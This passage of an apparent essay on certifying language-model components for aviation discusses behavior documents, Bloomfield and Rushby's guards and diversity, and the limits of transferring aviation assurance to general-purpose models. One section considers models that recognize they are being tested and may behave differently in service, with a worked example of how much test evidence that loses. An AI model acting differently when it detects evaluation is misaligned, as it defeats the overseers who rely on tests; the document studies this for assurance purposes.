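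An applicant could still include a behavior document in the record, ranked below the requirements for the function. The applicant would have to specify which version of the document applies, as with the different versions of the ACAS Xu tables, and that the aircraft's requirements prevail in a conflict. Individual rules that are clear enough to test could themselves become requirements.

### Relying on the surrounding system

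Bloomfield and Rushby would put as little trust in the model as possible. They distinguish a "trustworthiness" perspective on assurance, in which engineers try to show that the AI component itself behaves well, from a "dependability" perspective, in which engineers must understand every critical component almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for machine learning, so they surround the model with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand.

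Their argument rests partly on how much testing can establish. If a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another $n$ hours without one. If they already have strong reason to believe the system contains no faults, the same test supports confidence in roughly another $10n$ hours. Authorities can then proceed in stages. A new system might need 100,000 failure-free hours across the fleet in its first year, which 10,000 hours of testing could support. Experience from that year would then support the next.

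The tenfold gain depends on understanding why the system works. Nobody understands large language models in this way, so their developers may not be able to claim the gain. Developers can claim it for a guard made of conventional software, because engineers can trace the guard's code to written requirements.

In the clearance example, a guard could reject a heading of 400 degrees, a level above the aircraft's ceiling, or an altitude below the surrounding terrain. These checks need no AI. But if the controller said 110 and the model displays 120, both values are plausible, and a guard would have to interpret the audio to catch the error. Bloomfield and Rushby identify this as the main difficulty with guards. A self-driving car's guard needs the positions of other vehicles, and engineers may need machine learning to determine those too.

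One of their remedies is diversity, meaning several components that work in different ways. Suppose two recognizers each give a wrong value for 1% of clearances, and the display goes blank when they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong for only 1 clearance in 10,000. But if half of each recognizer's errors occurred on the same garbled transmissions, where both guess the most familiar level, the display would be wrong for at least 1 clearance in 200. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share such guesses. A data link text message from the controller, where available, would be a much better check.

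Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest what they call micro-ODDs and layers of guards, in which a guard that uses some AI has a simpler guard of its own. They accept that real systems will combine both perspectives, placing some trust in the model and some in its surroundings.

Guards help less when nobody can define an acceptable output. One finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference was a cockpit system that organizes information and compares options for the crew. Ryan reports that its maker said "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which makes the pilot the guard. But EASA warns that just placing a human in the loop is not enough, and a pilot dealing with an emergency has little time to find an option the system left out. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby include rules based on principles, ethics or "constitutions" among the possible means of enforcement. A behavior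 document could then supply rules for a separate monitor, though someone would still have to turn them into checks that conventional software could perform.

### Models that recognize tests

Every route relies on tests, and tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in service. Engineers usually worry that the test data contain the wrong conditions. Advanced language models raise another problem because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

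A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would in service, but an applicant who wants to use the results as evidence has to show that it does.

A worst case shows how much evidence could be lost. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests, recognizes 900 of them, and always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Only the other 100 provide evidence about its behavior in service:

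$$\frac{3}{1{,}000} = 0.3\% \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \frac{3}{100} = 3\%$$

The limit on the failure rate is 10 times as high, and running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to lower it.

The clearance display largely avoids this problem. Engineers can record real radio traffic and give the model the same inputs and prompt it would receive in an aircraft. If they also switch off the random choice of words that many language models use, a frozen model should normally give the same output in the test as in flight. They could also run the display on real flights with its output hidden from the crew. According to mefby, EASA's proposed Issue 03 allows for this kind of "shadow" operation.

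Engineers can test a transcription component by replaying recordings because its transcript doesn't change what the controller says next. An assistant that takes a series of actions changes its own later inputs, so engineers have to simulate the effects of those actions, and the model may detect that the simulation is artificial. The assumption that tests represent real use is therefore weakest for the most open-ended functions, where the written record is also least detailed.

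### How much of aviation's approach transfers

The first argument for applying this guidance to general-purpose models is that an authority approves an aircraft design, in which every component has a purpose, so it never has to decide whether a language model is safe in general. The Overarching Properties apply however engineers built the component, and they require someone to state what it is for, where it will operate and what happens if it fails. The clearance example suggests that once people have chosen the model's job, they can answer these questions about as well for a general-purpose model as for a purpose-built speech recognizer.

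The same questions would be useful outside aviation. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patients' records could list the types of record, decide which omissions are dangerous, and have doctors write the annotation rules. Someone must also have the power to reject inadequate answers, as an aviation authority does.

The case against applying aviation's method to general-purpose models is that people buy these models to handle requests that nobody anticipated. Aviation's method works by using an ODD to exclude such requests or by responding to them with a blank display. For a public assistant with millions of users, most of the value and much of the risk lie in uses that the developer never listed, and no stakeholder can state the desired behavior for all of them.

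In aviation, functions change slowly, accident investigators publish what went wrong, and one designer is responsible for the whole aircraft. Most users of general-purpose models lack these conditions. A supplier may replace a model within months, and each new version would need its own assurance. The supplier might also refuse to disclose the training data that a reviewer would want to see.

The objection is convincing for a model offered to the public for any purpose, because an argument for Intent then has no definite behavior to refer to. It is much weaker for a frozen model with one job in a larger system. Suppliers could make such a model easier to certify for that job by keeping old versions available for the life of the product and stating which test recordings were in the training data. An applicant would still have to write the requirements and the ODD, since only the people who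 want the function know what they need it to do.
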